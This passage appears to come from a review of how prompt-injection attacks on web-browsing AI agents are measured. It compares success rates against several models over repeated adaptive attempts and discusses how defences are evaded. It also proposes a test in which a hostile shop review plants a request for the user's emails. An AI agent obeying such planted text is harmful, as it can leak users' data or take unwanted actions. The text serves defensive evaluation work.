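Some of the increase may have come from pop-ups that were better at persuading the agent rather than at evading the defence. Zhang and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack against the undefended Qwen agent, which would have separated the two effects. They did take pages that had worked on Qwen and test them on another model, Gemma 4 12B, with and without the same defence. The defences stopped very few of these adapted attacks. In the setting with page elements, pages written to get past SnapGuard succeeded 91.3% of the time either way, and those written to get past DeAction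 succeeded 87.1% of the time with the defence and 93.5% without it.

All the agents in these tests ran small models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest browsing agents. The attacker was also a small model and had only ten rounds, so a stronger attacker with more rounds might succeed more often.

### One attempt and sixty-four

The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues measured success both per attempt and over repeated attempts. They tried real injections on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks each. If an injection failed, a language model revised it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows five of the seven agents. Its last two columns separate attacks meant only to change the agent's answer from attacks meant to change something else, such as a file or a message.

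| Agent's model | Original text | Up to 64 attempts | Goals that change the answer | Goals that change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A single attempt succeeds a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Sonnet 5, but after 64 attempts, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeed twice as often. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have identical scores on the original text but very different ones against the persistent attacker. A single-attempt rate can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as understate the risk.

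The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 64 would succeed about 73% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 27% against GPT-5.5. The actual figures were 31% and 65%. The attacker learns from each failure, which raises the rate, but some tasks resist every attempt, which lowers it. On 284 of the 1,024 tasks, the attacker succeeded against all seven agents.

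The kind of harm matters as much as the number of attempts. Most successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 only changed what it told the user. A false answer could still cost the user money, for example by misstating a price, but it can't delete all their emails. Averaging the two kinds of attack goal together would hide the difference between false answers and harmful actions.

Testers should also count attempts made while searching for an attack separately from attempts on the victim. An attacker can practise 64 times on a private copy of the agent and post only the version that worked. The victim then encounters the attack only once, but the attack's chance of success is close to MUZZLE's 86.7% for discovered attacks, not to the rate for a first guess. A search that stops at its first success may count a lucky run as a working attack. Rerunning the chosen text, as Zhang and colleagues did,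 shows whether it works reliably. The companies' published rates for their own agents are hard to compare partly because they mix these measures.

### An attack can raise task completion

Comparing task completion with and without a defence while the agent is under attack can be a misleading way to measure how much the defence interferes with the agent's work. In the tests of WebMCP-Phalanx, with malicious tools present, the agent completed 66 of 80 tasks without protection and 56 with the full defence, so the defence seems to have reduced the number of completed tasks by ten.

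But with no attack at all, the agent completed only 61. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the shopping task, where the malicious tool's name sounded like a sensible step in a checkout and led the agent to complete more of the purchase than it otherwise would have. The defended agent completed five fewer tasks than the unattacked agent, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.48).

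An attack can also make a defence look better than it is by lowering the undefended agent's completion rate. In the Prismata tests, the undefended agent completed 29.9% of tasks when nobody attacked it and none under one pop-up attack. The defence raised completion under that attack to 19.9%, a gain of about 20 points, but this was still about 10 points below the rate without an attack.

Lee and colleagues conclude that testers should compare task completion only with a run that has no attack. Testers need to make that comparison for the defended agent both with and without an attack. With PromptGuard 2, the agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's tasks without an attack, slightly more than the undefended agent, but only 20.8% under attack, because the detector discards a whole result when it finds an injection. A tester who looked only at the unattacked runs would conclude that the detector does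 not reduce task completion.

### A test for text that outlasts its source

None of these benchmarks was designed to measure residual exposure. A test that does could start from the kettle errand. A review at Shop A contains a request for the user's recent emails, which the agent can't obtain until it opens the webmail much later. Once the agent has read the review, the tester closes the tab, removes any tools the shop supplied and replaces the page with a clean copy. The agent can no longer reread the review on the page, so any later harm has to come from what it kept.

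| What to vary | Suggested conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2, 10 or 40 harmless steps before the webmail | Shows whether the influence fades |
| Sites | The same number of steps on one site or on five | Separates the effect of changing sites from that of time |
| Opportunities | One email to send, or several | Separates lasting influence from repeated chances |
| Removal | Nothing removed, source removed, or source and history removed | Shows how much each kind of removal helps |
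| Planted text | Hostile review, or a harmless one of the same length | Shows how much an unrelated paragraph distracts the agent |

The user's task should stay the same as the distance grows, with only harmless steps added, because otherwise longer runs may also be harder. The task should also require a real fact from Shop A, such as the price, so that a defence that deletes everything the agent has read would fail the task even though it protects the mailbox.

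The tester should record the step at which the first harmful act occurs, not just whether one occurs. Let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of previously unharmed runs in which harm occurs at step *i*. The share still unharmed after *n* steps is then

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) ⋯ (1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> soon drops to zero while the agent still has chances to do harm, the planted text has lost its influence. If it stays above zero, a longer task is more dangerous. The record should also include near misses, such as a false claim in the agent's plan or a request for the user to approve an invented payment. Saving the full context at each step would show whether the agent still had the review itself or only a summary.

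A tester would need about 290 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 80% to 70%. If an attack never succeeds in 300 runs, its true success rate is probably below 1%.

An adaptive attacker in this test would need feedback from the end of the task. MUZZLE's quick screening wouldn't work, because it keeps only wordings that change the model's next step, so it would discard a text that does nothing until the agent opens the mailbox.

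The cross-page experiment in the Phalanx study comes closest to this design. It removes a tool and measures harm on the next page, but it tests only one distance, with 20 runs per condition. WASP could supply some of the material for a fuller test. *AgentWatcher* (2026) notes that in all 84 of WASP's attack cases, the planted instruction appears only on the first page. Any later step towards the attacker's goal therefore depends on something the agent has kept. However, *AgentWatcher* measures only the agent's response to that first page, and WASP doesn't make the agent wait before it can do harm.

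MUZZLE's attacks across two sites show that text on one site can cause damage on another. But the agent could go straight to the second site, and the hostile text stayed on the first. AgentDyn has longer tasks, and attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded most often in runs of about six steps. Task completion under attack fell from 100% in runs of two steps to 23.6% in runs of more than ten. Runs of different lengths were also different tasks, so these results can't show whether planted text has less effect as the agent takes more steps. AdaptiveVPI stops its agents after 8 or 12 steps.

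Two studies described earlier each cover something these benchmarks lack. Wen and colleagues compared injections that arrived at different points in a task, and Yang and colleagues followed planted text through saved memory into later tasks. A tester could combine their methods with real web pages and a source that disappears.
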